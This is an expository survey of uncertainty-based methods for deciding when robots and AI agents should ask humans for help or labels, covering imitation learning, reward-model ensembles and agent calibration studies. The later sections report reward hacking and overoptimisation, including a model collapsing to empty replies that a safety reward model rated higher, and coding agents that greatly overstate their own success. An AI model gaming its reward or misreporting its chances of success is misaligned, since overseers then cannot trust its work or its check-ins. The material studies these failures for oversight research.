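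Disagreement mainly detects unfamiliar situations, but a robot can also fail in familiar ones. The packing arm may have closed its gripper on hundreds of watches and still need millimetre accuracy. Some earlier methods instead predicted how much the robot's action would differ from the human's. That signal can also be misleading, because a large difference is harmless while the gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

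*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a second signal, so that the robot uses both novelty and risk. Novelty is the variance among the actions proposed by an ensemble of policies. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task, with later successes counting for less. The robot asks for help if either signal is above its threshold.

The supervisor states a budget, such as requests for help on 1% of steps, and the system sets each of these thresholds at the level that only 1% of past situations exceeded. The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below its past median. This condition is stricter than the one for requesting help, which stops control from flipping back and forth.

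In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. It started with 30 demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 steps with a human on call. The researchers also trained versions with only one of the two signals. The last two columns are averages per successful attempt.

| Trigger | Success alone | Success with help | Requests in use | Human actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
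| Novelty or risk | 73/100 | 20/20 | 1.35 | 43.6 |
| Novelty only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 1.39 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 0.33 | 35.1 |
| Human decides (HG-DAgger) | 57/100 | 20/20 | 1.15 | 20.3 |

Using both signals clearly produced a better-trained robot. Part of its advantage over the novelty-only robot may come from the amount of teaching, since the human performed more than five times as many actions when training it. But the risk-only robot received nearly as much teaching and did no better than the novelty-only one, so it also mattered which situations the human demonstrated. The evidence on check-ins is weaker, because with help available, the robot that used both signals succeeded in only two more of 20 attempts than the novelty-only robot, which could easily be chance.

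Each robot in the table also used the same trigger in training and deployment, so the comparison can't show whether sharing a trigger is best. Testing that would require training a robot with one trigger and deploying it with another, for example by taking the robot that learned from both signals and letting it ask for help based on risk alone.

The method also worked on a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be higher in training than in deployment, when the robot is usually better, and lower at night, when fewer people are available. That would keep the signals and change the thresholds,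 which is the second of the four designs.

### A signal learned without the expert

In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) separate learning from asking completely. Their agent, HULA, learns by trial and error from rewards and never calls an expert in training. While it learns, it estimates its average return, meaning the total reward it can expect from a given situation, and the average of the squared return. Together these give the variance:

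variance of return = average squared return − (average return)².

Once deployed, the agent asks the expert for its next move whenever the variance is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold takes more of the expert's time, so the same trained agent can be adjusted to how much time the expert has.

They tested it in three small grid worlds. Two had slippery floors, where the agent moved as intended only 45% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. One of these had traps and the other a risky shortcut. The expert never slipped. In the third, the expert saw the whole map, but the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself, so different places could look identical to it.

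In the slippery worlds, the signal suits check-ins but not labels. The agent can learn the best move for every square by itself, so the only uncertainty left is the chance of slipping, which is aleatoric. The agent would learn nothing from a label next to a trap, but asking the expert there is still worthwhile because the expert's move is certain to work.

For comparison, Singi and colleagues trained a second kind of agent that could call the expert during training and was penalized for each call. Training each of these agents in the slippery worlds took about 70,000 expert calls. In the trap world, HULA performed as well as they did with the same number of calls after training. In the world with limited vision, HULA did better when the budget was above two calls and no more than eight, and about the same with larger budgets.

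HULA earned less in the shortcut world because it had planned its route as if it would never get help, so it avoided the shortcut. The other agent had learned that help would be available and headed for the place where it would need it. A trigger added after training can improve individual moves, but it can't make the agent choose a plan that relies on help. The penalty's drawback was that no setting produced an agent that could finish the shortcut world with just two calls.

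Variance also doesn't distinguish likely failure from likely success. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the robot succeeds with probability *p*. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and equals 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. A robot that is very likely to fail would therefore be as unlikely to ask for help as one that is very likely to succeed. ThriftyDAgger's risk signal would be near 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

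The earlier rule for deferral requires an estimate of whether a person could do better, and neither signal measures this. For robots that explore an area, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) addresses the problem by training the request policy on how much progress followed each human intervention in past missions and how well the robot could progress by itself.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

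Retraining on a worker's corrections changes the signal that triggered them. Suppose the packing arm hands control to a worker whenever the disagreement among its policies is above 0.10. A watch with an awkward strap scores 0.16, so the worker takes over and demonstrates how to pack it. Engineers retrain all the policies on that demonstration, and the next such watch scores 0.08. The policies have learned to agree faster than they have learned the task, so the arm now packs these watches without handing over control, even if it still drops one in five.

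*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also criticizes preset thresholds, and adds that uncertainty often doesn't match when a human would step in. ThriftyDAgger avoids some of the drift by recalculating its thresholds from the situations the robot has visited, but a budget of 1% stays the same however often the robot fails.

*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the supervisor choose a target result instead of a threshold. The target can be a level of sensitivity, which is the share of the robot's would-be mistakes that it asks about, or a minimum success rate for the robot and human together. The system then adjusts the threshold to meet that target.

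1. When the robot asks, it shows the action it was planning. The human approves or rejects it, which reveals whether the robot would have been right at that level of uncertainty.
2. The system fits a line to its past uncertainty scores and uses it to correct older scores for the general decline since then.
3. From the answered cases, it fits a curve that gives the chance of a mistake at each level of uncertainty.
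4. For cases where the robot didn't ask, it uses the curve to fill in a guess about whether the action was wrong.
5. It picks the threshold that would have caught the chosen share of mistakes.

They measured how much steps 2 and 4 matter by training a network to read handwritten digits.

| Target sensitivity | Full method | Without correcting for decline | Without filling in unasked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
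| 50% | 49.7% | 44.8% | 23.6% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 62.8% |

Drift did modest harm, mostly early in training, when uncertainty fell fastest. Learning only from the cases the arm had asked about did far more harm. If the arm makes 100 mistakes and asks about the 60 with the highest uncertainty, it knows of only those 60. Judging by its record, it would appear to catch every mistake and be able to ask less often.

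The method also makes random queries, regardless of uncertainty, on 10% of cases in the digit test and 20% in the robot tests. These queries supply labels for cases where the robot's uncertainty is low. They are also its only way to discover confident mistakes, which escape both labelling and check-ins when the two share an estimate. When retraining, the system gives recent confident mistakes the highest priority. The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues that learns safely from a mentor also relies on random queries. Random queries cause some needless interruptions, and a robot that makes them 20% of the time can't be set to catch fewer than 20% of its mistakes.

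Showing the planned action also saves teaching effort. If the plan is right, the worker approves it and it becomes a demonstration. If the arm was told to pack the red watch but plans to pack the blue one, the worker can relabel the plan as a correct example of packing the blue watch and then show the right action. On simulated tabletop tasks, robots trained this way matched or outperformed robots trained with ThriftyDAgger and two other methods, and needed fewer full demonstrations. They did especially well with objects that had never appeared in their training commands.

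Those tests used a simulated teacher, so the effort required from a human is uncertain. On a real engine-assembly task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average and demonstrating the action took 7.0 seconds. Including the time the robot needed to process images, move and reset, the totals were about 37 and 40 seconds. Luijkx and colleagues also found that if every kind of feedback took equal effort, their method would require the most effort to train. The method needs a human who can judge a plan before the robot carries it out, so it suits tasks like picking up a bolt better than continuous steering.

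### When the person changes their mind

A robot can't tell from disagreement among its policies that the human now wants something else. If the worker has always packed watches face up and decides to pack them face down, every policy trained on the old examples will still choose face up, and the robot will be confident in the wrong choice.

In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) update the uncertainty estimate during use, without waiting for the next round of training. Their method, ConformalDAgger, draws an interval around the robot's predicted action and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Whenever the system sees what the human would do, it adjusts the margin:

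new margin = old margin + (step size / *p*) × (miss − α).

"Miss" is 1 if the human's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the tolerated miss rate, and *p* is the chance of seeing the human's action at that moment. With α at 10%, a miss widens the margin by 0.9 of a step and a hit narrows it by 0.1, so the margin stays steady on average when one action in ten is a miss. Dividing by *p* gives each observation more weight when observations are rare. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that size their intervals from past errors and make no assumption about how the model works.

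In a simulation, a robot learned to place a cup at one location, and then the human began to prefer another. Before the change, the human was in control about 20% of the time with both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, which relies on ensemble disagreement and a predicted error. In the first episode after the change, the human's share rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger and about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The extra corrections helped the robot learn the new location sooner. ConformalDAgger had little or no advantage when the human's preference stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed. Results were similar for a real robot arm wiping a whiteboard when its teacher switched from straight strokes to zigzags.

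The mathematical guarantee covers the long-run rate of misses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot tasks are short. The update also depends on seeing the human's actions. In these experiments, the human gave feedback 20% of the time without the robot asking, and on the real arm the interface prompted the teacher at random to get this feedback. If a robot's uncertainty were too low for it to ask and nobody stepped in, the margin would never change, and the robot wouldn't detect a change in what the human wanted.

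### Signals that separate kinds of trouble

Another way to avoid drift is to take the signal from outside the robot's policy. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate, from the robot's camera images, how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot hands over control if estimated progress drops sharply (for example, when an object slips) or stalls (for example, when the robot keeps missing a grasp). Retraining the robot doesn't change this model, so the researchers could keep the same settings between rounds.

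They compared the progress signal with ThriftyDAgger and four other triggers on four simulated tasks. They scored each trigger by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed attempts it flags and the share of successful attempts it doesn't flag. At its best settings, the progress signal scored at least 0.96 on every task, the highest of the six triggers. One group of settings also transferred to new tasks with no loss of accuracy and only slightly later warnings.

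A sharp drop in progress often means that something has already gone wrong. This signal can still trigger a request for training labels, since a robot needs examples of recovering from mistakes such as dropping an object. But it comes too late to trigger a request for approval when nobody can undo the mistake, as when the dropped object is an engraved watch.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses one set of probabilities to choose between different kinds of help. The robot generates several possible plans and predicts how each would turn out. A model that handles images and text then assigns a probability to each plan and to "none of the above". The researchers use labelled examples to calibrate a cut-off so that the options above it include the right one at a chosen rate. The robot decides what to do based on those options.

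- If one plan remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several remain, it asks a quick question, such as whether the user wants the block on the left or the right.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a human to take over and later trains on the correction.

The user's answer makes clear what they want, and only the third case leads to a laborious correction. In experiments, the robot needed fewer of these corrections than with earlier methods, whether the human or the robot decided when to hand over control. The arrangement is close to the third of the four designs, with shared beliefs and a separate decision for each purpose. However, the calibration relies on new tasks resembling the labelled examples, and training on corrections changes the plans the robot proposes. The cut-off may therefore need recalibrating with fresh examples after each round of training.

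### No trigger wins on every task

Most of these papers compare a new trigger with a few older ones on a few tasks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Its test is called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". An agent that has mastered its training tasks faces harder or unfamiliar ones, and at each step either acts or lets a simulated expert act. The agent's score is its reward minus a penalty for the expert's time, combined over a range of penalty sizes.

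The threshold is hard to set because the agent can't practise with the expert beforehand. The researchers therefore trained a weaker agent, had the original agent act as its expert, and kept the threshold that worked best for that pair. This threshold usually worked well, and choosing one under the real test conditions instead improved most results only slightly.

No trigger was best in every environment, and even the most successful methods came first in only three of the 19. That count makes the results look slightly less consistent than they were, because several methods are close variants that split wins between them. Still, asking at random, with only the rate tuned, beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. Scores based on the agent's own action probabilities clearly beat a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments.

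Danesh and colleagues also trained request policies with full access to the expert and the test tasks, which a real developer wouldn't have. These policies did substantially better than simple thresholds in 10 environments, so the thresholds were missing useful patterns. In 15 environments, such policies worked better when given the raw scene than when given only the agent's internal signals, so an agent trained only to do a task may not contain much usable information about when it will fail.

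YRC-Bench used simulated experts and a fixed penalty for each request, so we can infer little from its results about tired or busy people. The agent also never learned from the expert's actions, so a trigger that did well on the benchmark could still be a poor way to collect training data.

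## Uncertainty in reward models trained on human preferences

Developers often use human preferences to train the language models that run AI agents. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score highly. For this kind of training, Leike and colleagues proposed using the reward model's uncertainty both to choose what people label and to make an agent defer. Most later experiments have tested the labelling part of that proposal.

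### Scores, probabilities and disagreement

Suppose the refund assistant drafts two replies to the customer with the scratched watch, and a member of staff picks the better one. A reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted choice:

chance of preferring A to B = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)).

When two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents this way, using human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long.

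As with the refund requests, an ensemble of reward models gives two numbers for each pair of replies. The average probability reflects total uncertainty about which reply the person will choose, and the disagreement among the models estimates the epistemic part.

Disagreement between raw scores can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. If one model scores two replies 1 and 0 and another scores them 6 and 5, both predict the same preference. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, so a difference in that level between models doesn't indicate uncertainty.

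### A good average and weak disagreement

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tests whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons people have to make. It estimates that 100,000 careful comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

They started with a 417-million-parameter language model, which is tiny by current standards. To make each member of the ensemble, they copied this model, replaced its final layer with a random one, and fine-tuned the whole copy on a different random half of the data. The data were human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried three ways of choosing which comparison to label.

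- Uncertainty sampling took the comparison the ensemble was least confident about.
- Thompson sampling picked a member of the ensemble at random and took the case to which that member gave the highest reward.
- Variance sampling took the comparison on which the members' probabilities differed most.

None of the three produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did. Yet the ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated when it had trained on the full dataset.

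To compare the ensemble's disagreement with its error, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then measured the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

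The ensemble's average probability was accurate enough to set a threshold for passing doubtful comparisons to a person. The disagreement within the ensemble gave little information about which labels would correct the model's errors. The average probability didn't help to choose labels either, probably because people often differ about which summary is better. For many comparisons near 50%, as with the scratched watch, one more label is close to a coin toss.

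Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members disagreed too little because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each copy stays close to the pretrained model, which also keeps the copies close to each other. They suggested pretraining several smaller models separately. They acknowledged that they tested only one task and that choosing from a fixed collection of summaries may have understated what active learning can do.

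Christiano and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They used three reward predictors, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they would show people, and kept the pairs with the highest variance in predicted preference. By Gleave and Irving's count, this saved labels in around three quarters of the robotics tasks and Atari games, though in some tasks it did worse than random choice. The predictors hadn't been fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model, which fits Gleave and Irving's explanation, but the agents also kept producing new behaviour to compare, which could also explain the success. Christiano and colleagues called variance a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose queries based on value of information.

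Theory also supports asking for labels where plausible reward functions disagree. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) proved that this needs few labels if the learner's class of functions includes the true pattern of human answers and those answers are never too close to 50:50. Summaries that divide readers evenly violate the second condition. Even in simulated control, *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from choosing uncertain pairs over random ones, and a much larger effect from how much behaviour each query covers.

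### Choosing comparisons for newer language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The active method chose the prompts on which the model's replies were most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implied reward. Both methods used the same number of labels, all from AI judges.

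This table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the model before preference training. The task was to give harmless replies, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Judge | Language model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
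| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection also took 181 seconds per round, compared with nine for random selection. Its clearest benefit was stability. With random selection, Gemma-2B's scores on general ability tests fell by an average of about 10 percentage points when it trained on one weaker judge's labels and 12 when it trained on another's, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its scores barely changed. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and its second step favours clear differences in quality over doubtful ones, so the result doesn't rule out other uses of uncertainty.

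Melikidze and colleagues separated those two ideas in their ActiveUltraFeedback experiments. They used each selection rule to build a dataset from the same prompts, then trained a language model and a reward model on it. The gains below are improvements over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
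|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always one large and one small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than random for the language model and slightly better for the reward model, though the improvement fell just short of what Melikidze and colleagues considered significant. An uncertain comparison often involves two replies of similar quality, which gives the language model little to imitate or avoid. At least with DPO, always pairing a large model's reply with a small model's worked as well for the language model as choosing the largest plausible gap, and it needed no uncertainty estimate. The best labels therefore depend on which model will learn from them, so a single score may not be enough even for choosing training labels.

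The largest reported saving in comparisons comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched a standard method that used 200,000. A larger reward model simulated the human choices. The team's own reward model has several small networks on top of one shared language model, and the differences between these networks guide which replies to compare. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the untrained model, whereas the team updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. The team also added a small positive amount to each training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing. The tenfold saving reflects all these changes together, so it doesn't measure the benefit of uncertainty alone.

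People can also focus on correcting an AI annotator's mistakes. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every pair of replies and a reward model trains on those labels. The system then looks for pairs where the reward model scores the reply labelled as better about the same as the other, or lower, because these labels are the most likely to be wrong. It automatically reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, sends others to people, and repeats the process. On two datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. The method relies on conflicts between the reward model and existing labels, and a deployed agent facing a new request has no existing label to compare against.

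### Sending doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge

A system can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide which comparisons to send to another model. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a fast reward model with 8 billion parameters on about 6,800 human comparisons. The model estimates its epistemic uncertainty from how far a new comparison is from its training data. If that uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before answering.

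They tested this on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to detect reward models that favour style over content. As a baseline, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen cases to the judge.

| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain cases sent | Accuracy, random cases sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
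| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on the uncertain cases, so comparing at equal numbers of calls slightly overstates the method's advantage. At 44.1%, the method took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 for random routing. Interpolating between the random results suggests random routing would reach about 78.5% in 3,007 seconds, which would cut the method's lead from 4.8 points to 3.4.

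The benefit was smaller when the researchers used these verdicts to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model's win rate was 28.1% without the judge's help, 28.5% when about 18% of comparisons were chosen at random to go to the judge, and 29.8% when a similar share was chosen by uncertainty. On another test, MT-Bench, the best results for the two kinds of routing tied.

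Uncertainty may have worked better here than in Gleave and Irving's experiment because the judge's answer was useful immediately, like a manager's answer to a check-in. The judge was also far more accurate than the reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty because they expected a stronger judge to be little help where people's preferences are divided. Their choice fits the rule for deferring to someone who can also be wrong, but we can't tell from a comparison with random routing whether total uncertainty would have worked better.

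They also suggest adding the judge's answers to the reward model's training data. The same score and threshold would then determine both when to query the judge and which examples to learn from, as in the first of the four designs. They haven't tested this. The system queries another AI model during training, so it isn't yet an example of a deployed agent checking in with its principal.

### What the deployed agent inherits

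After training, developers usually deploy the language model without the reward model. If three reward models disagree about whether to refund engraved watches, the assistant could learn from their average score to pay such refunds, with no record of the disagreement. With DPO, there is no separate reward model to deploy.

A developer could keep the reward model running and have it score each action before the agent takes it, but the model's probabilities describe which of two outputs an annotator would prefer. It might assign a 99% probability that an annotator would prefer a polite payment confirmation to a rude one, even if both messages confirm a £400 payment to the wrong Harris. To decide whether to check in, the assistant needs an estimate of the chance that the payment is wrong, and the annotators who compared the messages may have known nothing about the shop's suppliers.

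### Training finds the outputs that reward models overrate

Training against a reward model also makes its errors more harmful. Suppose the assistant drafts 16 equally good replies, and the reward model overrates some and underrates others at random. The reply with the highest score is the most overrated one. This can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

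Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how far this can go. If the ensemble's average error is normally distributed with variance *v*, and the system picks the best-scoring of *K* candidates, then

expected overstatement ≤ √(2*v* ln *K*),

leaving aside any error that is the same for every candidate. With *v* = 1, the limit is 2.4 points for 16 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000. Averaging *J* reward models reduces *v*, but only as far as their errors differ. If each has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

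*v* = σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, five models reduce *v* from 1 to 0.6, and 100 reduce it only to about 0.5. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models reduced the error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

Disagreement between reward models can't reveal errors that all the models share. If every model in an ensemble gives an extra point to replies that apologise, the scores are the same as they would be if apologising really made a reply one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Training on these scores will still push the assistant towards apologising. An agent that checked in only when its reward models disagreed would therefore not ask about the behaviour that training had distorted.

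They also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, where a small language model wrote 32 answers to each and the system kept the one with the highest score. At least one answer was right for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by the average score of five reward models gave a right answer for only 10%. Penalising answers on which the five disagreed made no measurable difference. Compared with using a single model, averaging raised the share of right answers by about three percentage points and reduced the overstatement of scores. Afrin and Shihab also cite earlier work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles help more when their members differ before fine-tuning, as Gleave and Irving had suggested, but that training can still exploit the failures all members share.

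Oh and colleagues report an extreme case in which they trained Gemma-2B using scores from Beaver, a reward model built for safety. Gemma-2B's average reply shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and to four after 300. By step 500, all 16 replies they sampled were empty. Over the same period, the share of new replies that Beaver rated above the original ones rose from 50% to more than 70%. A check-in rule based on Beaver's ratings would have let most of the empty replies through without a check-in.

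Collecting new comparisons as behaviour changes can correct some of these errors. When Christiano and colleagues gathered human feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Feedback throughout training prevented this. But Beaver labelled new replies throughout Gemma-2B's training, and the new labels repeated its earlier mistake. The correction has to come from a source that doesn't share the error, such as a person or an exact check of the answer.

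Such a source also has to cover outputs the reward models agree on, as the random queries in ASKDAGGER do for a robot's confident actions. Proving that the remaining error is small takes many such checks. On the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers for these checks, and the error limit they could guarantee was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

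## How well language-model agents know when they are about to fail

Without a reward model to consult, a deployed language-model agent has to base its check-ins on some other estimate of whether it will succeed.

### Where an agent's confidence comes from

The four common sources of such an estimate differ in how much access to the model they need and how much computation they use while a task is running.

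| Source | How it works | Access needed | Extra cost at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | Text only | One line of output |
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | Generate the step several times and compare the results | Text only | Several times the normal cost |
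| Probes | Train a small classifier to read the model's internal activity | The model's internals | Almost none |

Many companies sell access to their models without revealing probabilities or internal activity, so their customers can estimate uncertainty only from stated confidence or sampling. Sampling takes a lot of computation on long tasks, because ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations. The refund assistant can safely draft its next action ten times and compare the drafts, but it can't repeat a whole task ten times if the task ends in a payment. Stated confidence is therefore often the only practical signal during a task.

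Actions are also harder to compare than answers. Software can group "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as the same answer. But Lin and colleagues point out that differently worded database queries may return the same result, and that repeating a query an hour later may return a different one. They found no study testing whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict whether an agent's actions are correct.

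### Confidence in steps and confidence in the task

Suppose the assistant needs 20 steps to settle a complicated return, and each step has a 95% chance of being right. The chance of getting the whole task right depends on how strongly errors at different steps are correlated.

- If errors are independent, the chance is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%.
- If errors always coincide, the chance is 95%. This could happen if one job in 20 comes with an out-of-date copy of the shop's rules, which spoils every step.
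- If errors never coincide, the chance can be zero. Every job could contain exactly one wrong step, in a different place each time.

The assistant's 95% is perfectly calibrated at every step in all three cases. To get the chance for the whole task, one has to multiply different numbers:

chance of success = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ₂₀),

where λ*ₜ* is the chance that step *t* fails given that every earlier step succeeded. When errors coincide, λ₁ is 5% and the rest are zero. When every job has exactly one error, the chance of failure rises from 1/20 at the first step to 1/19 at the second and finally to certainty at the last. The formula also assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step.

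Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores through text commands. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs got that far without a wrong step. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Errors tended to cluster in the same runs, so multiplying made the agent look less reliable than it was.

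Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can overstate its chance of getting every step right, because small overestimates compound. When Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, the average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

### Forecasts made partway through a task

An agent can forecast the outcome of the whole task directly instead of multiplying its estimates for each step. Lin and colleagues asked for such a forecast at every step and compared it with the task's eventual outcome. To do this, they grouped similar forecasts, found the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps.

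Researchers tested four models. Two answered 300 questions that required facts from several documents, with at most six steps per question. The other two did ALFWorld chores with a limit of 50 steps. As a baseline, the researchers predicted success from the step number alone. In the table, a positive gap means the forecast was too high.

| Model and task | Gap early in the task | Gap late in the task | Did forecasts rank runs better than the step number did? |
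|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 points | +29 points | Slightly, possibly by chance |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 points | +61 points | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | −12 points | +42 points | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | +30 points | +83 points | No |

On the chores, the step number had an AUROC of about 0.76 for both models (0.5 is chance). Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts scored 0.53. Llama's scored 0.29, which means its higher forecasts tended to come from runs that failed.

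The step number helps predict failure because successful runs finish early. The easiest kind of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Most runs still going at step 45 fail, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. For these two agents, even a crude rule such as "check in if the task is still unfinished at step 30" might work better than a confidence threshold.

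Overall calibration error can be low even when forecasts are far off at individual steps. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but its overall calibration error was only 0.125. Adjusting all the forecasts with one correction curve reduced this error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, the same kind of correction turned the forecasts into a nearly constant 11%, the share of all its forecasts that came from successful runs. This share was well below the 32% success rate per run because long, failing runs contributed more forecasts. The calibration error fell to almost zero, but the corrected forecasts did not help in choosing when to ask.

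A rule based on the step number has the weakness of working late in a run. Among runs with at least one wrong step, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models were on average at least 84% confident in their action. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the error, but no more than one in ten succeeded. The agents usually ran out of steps after using them on repairs. A check-in would have been most useful around the first error, when the agents' confidence in their actions gave little warning.

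The long runs used small models in one simulated environment, and the strongest model did only the short task. The late gap for Gemini is based on 13 forecasts. The results are good evidence that pooled scores can mislead, but weaker on how the best agents behave in long tasks.

### Overconfidence in stronger models

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three of the strongest coding agents at the start of 2026. Each tried to fix 100 software problems. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished code.

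| Agent | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code seemed to make the estimates slightly worse at separating successes from failures, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it correctly identified the hardest part of the problem, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing code that looked sensible but didn't work.

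Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An agent that checked in whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted both. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. For GPT, this only lowered all the estimates, which a simple correction could have done better. For Gemini and Claude, it seemed to lower the estimates more for faulty code, but the sample was too small to be sure.

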